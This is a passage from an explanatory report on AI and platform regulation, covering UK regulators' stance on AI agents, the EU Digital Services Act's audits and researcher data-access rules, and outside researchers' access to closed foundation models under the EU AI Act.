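The 2023 ratings are also limited by AWO's assumption that the government would carry out its policy paper and that Parliament would pass the Bill as it then stood. Parliament never did, so the ratings describe a legal system that never quite existed. Most of the reasons behind them still hold, however, because the Equality Act, the ombudsmen and the cost of going to court did not depend on the Bill.

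Marcus and colleagues pointed to a real case in which a DWP algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for possible fraud. The algorithm was not a chatbot, but the case shows that automated systems in the benefits system can affect people on a large scale. In Italy, the data protection authority ruled that Deliveroo had broken the law in how it used software to manage more than 8,000 riders. It applied the EU law from which the UK GDPR comes, so the weak protection AWO found for British workers may have been due as much to enforcement as to the law itself. The ICO would now find it harder to bring the same case, because the UK has loosened the rule on automated decisions.

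### The response from regulators and Parliament

Successive governments have held that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems under existing law. This has clear advantages, because regulators know their own sectors and general laws can apply to a new product immediately. A law written for today's chatbots might soon be out of date.

In 2026 regulators applied this approach to AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance in March. *When AI Acts* (Chan, 2026) explains that a business has the same duties to its customers whether people or AI agents deal with them, even if another company built the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law and require it to compensate customers. The ICO likewise said that organisations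 remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. Neither regulator proposed new legislation. Their joint forum with the FCA and the communications regulator Ofcom agreed that existing law applies, according to Ashurst's *exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*.

This answers AWO's first question, about duties in advance, more firmly than AWO did. The CMA's power to fine also improves the answer to its second question, at least for consumers. But the guidance is mainly about agents that businesses use to deal with customers, while the personal assistant in Ada's scenario acts for the customer. The regulators also recognised some of the problems AWO did. The CMA warned that people may rely on agents too much and stop checking what they do, and the ICO expected complex systems to make it harder for people to understand how organisations use their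 data. The law can therefore apply to AI, as the government says, even if many people would struggle to use it, as AWO argues.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a position closer to AWO's. Naik had shown it the 2023 ratings in a colour-coded table, with what he described as "a lot of red here and not much green". In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), the committee called for a new AI law, a single regulator that people could approach with concerns, and stronger rules on automated decisions. It also wanted regulators to approve some high-risk systems before anyone could use them. AWO was one influence among many, since the committee held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

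Under the CMA's guidance, a business is responsible to its customers for an AI agent it bought from someone else. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to this approach in its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), arguing that powerful developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them. Someone who has been harmed may still find it simpler to claim against the business they dealt with, so a new law might need to make both the developer and the business responsible.

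The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026. It had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners complained about the delay to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

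## Audits, researcher access and the EU AI Act

Under UK law, people mostly have to notice and prove AI harms themselves, and AWO found that they often can't. EU law requires more of companies before anyone complains. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms, has extra rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must look for systemic risks, or risks to society as a whole, such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. Auditors and researchers can then check their work.

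| Article | What has to happen | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The company assesses its systemic risks every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them | The company, its auditor and the European Commission |
| 35 | The company takes reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, such as changing how it recommends posts | The auditor and the Commission |
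| 37 | An independent auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, checks at least once a year whether it complies with the DSA | The Commission and the public |
| 40 | The company gives data to researchers who study the risks or the steps taken to reduce them | Auditors, the Commission and the public |

These steps depend on each other. If a company overlooks a risk, it won't try to reduce it, and an auditor who mainly reads the company's documents may overlook it too. Researchers with their own data have a better chance of catching the mistake. Mathias Vermeulen, who leads AWO's policy work, made this case soon after the EU agreed the DSA. *Researcher Access to Platform Data* (Vermeulen, 2022) describes researchers as "pathfinders" who spot new risks and "quasi-auditors" who test whether a company's measures work. The Commission can use their findings when it enforces the DSA, and it can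 fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

AWO has concentrated on researchers' access, and its known role in audits is small. It carried out none of the 19 audits in the first round, which the companies published in late 2024. Albert points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte did 17 of them. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023), which investigate platforms, responded publicly when the Commission consulted on its audit rules. It is unclear whether AWO also did, or has privately advised any platform or auditor.

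AWO covers the wider field in its newsletter, the Algorithm Governance Roundup, which combines policy news, new research and interviews. Esme Harrington, an associate at the firm, leads the newsletter, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Esme Harrington*. In September 2025 AWO interviewed Ema Prović, who had led work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The next interview it advertised was with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for auditing systems without exposing the data inside them.

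### What the first auditors checked

*Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems*, a 2021 report by Aneesh Pappu for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes six ways to audit an algorithm. In a code audit, the auditor reads the software. A survey asks users what they have experienced. In a scraping audit, a program collects what a platform displays, while an API audit obtains data through a channel the company provides for other software. A sock-puppet audit uses fake accounts to see what the platform shows to different kinds of people, and a crowd-sourced audit collects data from real users who volunteer it. Code and API audits usually need the company's cooperation. The other methods can work without it, although many platforms forbid scraping and fake accounts.

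The first DSA auditors mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, but they also looked at some code and tried some settings. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors had examined algorithms at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that they applied the same rules in very different ways. For instance, the DSA bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a child. At Meta, EY accepted users' stated ages. EY also reported that YouTube could tell children from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures.

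Auditors have an incentive to sound more certain than they are, because admitting what they don't know could leave their client with a worse result. KPMG wrote that it could not tell whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked properly throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY reached a positive conclusion about similar settings on YouTube without measuring how much they changed what users saw.

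Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may contain more detailed tests. Even so, they point out that auditors who trust a company's own explanations can miss false ones. TikTok, for example, attached "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers recommend that auditors simulate users and record how the algorithm responds, which is essentially the sock-puppet method.

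The legal scholar Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found a more basic problem. Where the rules were vague, EY's contract with Meta let Meta decide what they meant, so the audit tested Facebook partly against Meta's own definitions. For example, Meta had decided that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven violations in a year. Publishing these definitions lets regulators and campaigners challenge them, but an auditor who simply accepts them is not testing compliance with the law.

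The DSA also requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't save users' choice of this feed. Holznagel noted that EY's audit did not mention the problem. It was later addressed through litigation, which is the other half of AWO's work. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the choice last for Dutch users.

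Auditors also skipped many of the most important rules. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on systemic risk and on researchers' access to public data, because the Commission was investigating the company. EY argued that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. An industry group that includes the large accounting firms had recommended this approach. Holznagel found no basis for it in the DSA. EY's argument is also weak, because an auditor can give an opinion on the available evidence and state the limits of that evidence.

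The Commission was also investigating X, but FTI Consulting still assessed how X handled systemic risk, and it was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on that subject. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected the risks. X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices separately but did not provide that assessment.

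X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round, published in November 2025, it hired BDO, which gave no opinion where the Commission was investigating. Albert acknowledges that the DSA lets companies change auditors and that some other EU rules require it, since a long relationship with a client can also threaten an auditor's independence. X's motive is uncertain, but a company can replace a critical auditor with one whose industry group recommends giving no opinion in such cases, and other auditors will have noticed this. The Commission could largely solve the problem by ruling that auditors must give an opinion even during an investigation.

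The first audits support AWO's view that companies and their auditors need outside scrutiny. They offer less support for Vermeulen's hope that auditors would rely on independent research, because the auditors seem to have made little use of outside experts.

### How researchers get data

Article 40 offers two routes to data. The first, for non-public data, became fully usable on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) calls these rules central to the system because they define who qualifies and how to request data.

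Researchers apply to the regulator in the EU country where the company is based, which is often Ireland. They can also apply through their own national regulator, which gives an opinion but does not make the final decision. They must belong to a research organisation, which can be a university or a civil society group that does scientific research. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and make their published results free to read. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.

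If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it does, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. This route is about a year old, and it is unclear how many requests have given researchers what they asked for.

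The second route covers public data, such as how many people reacted to a politician's post. People called it the "CrowdTangle provision", after a tool that let researchers follow public posts until Meta, its owner, closed it in 2024. Researchers apply directly to each company, and *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) points out that companies may interpret the law differently. Vermeulen wrote in 2022 that companies would no longer have the final say over who gets data. This is true of the first route, but on the second a company can still refuse, and researchers then need a regulator or a court to overrule it.

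The Commission has opened proceedings over researchers' access to public data against X, TikTok, AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult. That December it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including the one on data access. The investigation of X had taken two years by then, a long delay for researchers who want to study an election.

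### Privacy and trade secrets

For years, companies' main reason for refusing to share data was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In *The Keys to the Kingdom* (2021), Vermeulen argued that the law need not prevent sharing. Some useful data, such as the results of design tests, isn't about identifiable people, so the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Companies can share personal data if they have a legal basis, and Vermeulen considered three.

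The first was users' consent. Users would need to know what the research was for and be able to withdraw, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. The second was "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh the value of the research against the risks to users, and so would let it judge studies of its own conduct. The third, a legal duty to share data, avoids both problems because the company no longer has to decide whether the research is worthwhile. Article 40 created that duty. Vermeulen also wanted an official code of conduct to settle practical questions, such as how thoroughly to anonymise data.

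A 2020 study that AlgorithmWatch published with the University of Amsterdam and a think tank also found that the GDPR need not prevent research. In 2022 a working group of academics, companies and campaigners drafted a code of the kind Vermeulen wanted. His influence on the law is hard to establish. He published a first draft of his essay in November 2020, and the Commission proposed the DSA the following month, so it must already have been working on the text. His later work on the subject includes contributing to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Access to Social Media Data for Public Interest Research* (2023).

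Data sharing can be lawful and still be unsafe. An example from AWO's own history is Cambridge Analytica, which got its Facebook data from an app built by a Cambridge academic. Under Article 40, a regulator checks the researchers, their purpose and their security, which are safeguards that Facebook lacked then. Researchers can also analyse data on a company's systems without taking a copy.

Strict vetting and secure access seem better than removing personal details or adding statistical noise to the data, at least for studies of discrimination. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, anonymised or incomplete data can hide differences in how an algorithm treats groups of people. Noise caused problems for Social Science One, a research partnership with Facebook that in 2018 promised about a petabyte of data on the links people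 clicked. Facebook built a system that added noise to protect users, and Vermeulen recounts that by September 2019 researchers had received only seven gigabytes.

On trade secrets, Vermeulen argued that the DSA already gave auditors access to all relevant data and trusted them to keep it confidential, and that researchers who met the same standard should get the same treatment. The comparison is imperfect because researchers want to publish their findings, and a company can't choose them or easily bind them by contract. Under the final law, a company can cite trade secrets to ask for a change to a data request, but its commercial interests should not prevent access to data that the research needs.

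### Closed AI models

AWO later applied the same argument to AI companies. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models outsiders could use only through the company's own products and interfaces. They interviewed researchers and compared the companies' policies between March and August 2024, so some details are now out of date. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, commissioned the report, as its *Unlocking AI research* explains.

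They found that companies largely chose who could study their models and on what terms. Safety researchers often try to make a model produce harmful output, which breaks the companies' rules and looks the same as real misuse. Midjourney closed the accounts of researchers who were testing whether its image generator copied protected work, and did not refund them. Companies could also change a model or its filters without notice, which made experiments hard to repeat. None of the six companies shared information about how people used their models.

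Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that companies promise not to punish good-faith research, offer a fast appeal to researchers who lose their accounts, and keep versions of their models stable. They also wanted an independent body to decide who gets deeper access, and thought governments might have to make this compulsory, citing Article 40 of the Digital Services Act as an example. That article may already cover some AI products, such as a chatbot that is part of a very large search engine. In July 2025 AWO noted that ChatGPT itself might soon pass 45 million EU users. OpenAI has since reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature, but the extra duties begin only after the Commission designates a service.

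The EU AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier AI systems, does less for researchers. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But as Harrington and Vermeulen pointed out, the Act does not require companies to give independent researchers access. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to sue them for good-faith work. But signing is voluntary, and the companies choose the evaluators.

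Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing chatbot data than social media data, because people often tell chatbots things they would never post. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore suggested asking users to donate their conversations. This protects privacy, but people are unlikely to donate the embarrassing or malicious conversations that researchers may most need to see. Trade secrets also matter more, since a model's internal settings are the product. Researchers can study much of the model's behaviour without access to those settings. For deeper work, the report suggested secure rooms or a system like OpenMined's, in which an auditor writes a test using mock data, the company runs it on the real model, and the auditor receives only the results.

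Access can be expensive for researchers, who may need to send a model thousands of questions, because companies charge for heavy use. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits to a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers, but companies can stop such donations at any time. An independent body would cost more, because it would need experts who can judge both the research and the security risks. Harrington and Vermeulen suggested using existing bodies, such as the EU's AI Office, but acknowledged that the Office would need more money. Charging developers a fee would be fairer than relying on donations, provided that developers had no say in which projects the body approved.

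The AI Act also gives rights to people affected by AI, a subject outside AWO's 2024 report. Anyone can complain to a national regulator about a breach. Organisations that use high-risk systems to help make decisions about people, for instance on credit, must tell those people. Someone who suffers a serious effect can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These rules would help someone like the mortgage applicant in AWO's UK study, who had no reason to suspect that software had assessed them wrongly. The Act does not give such applicants a right to compensation, though. They may also have to wait for an explanation, because the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.
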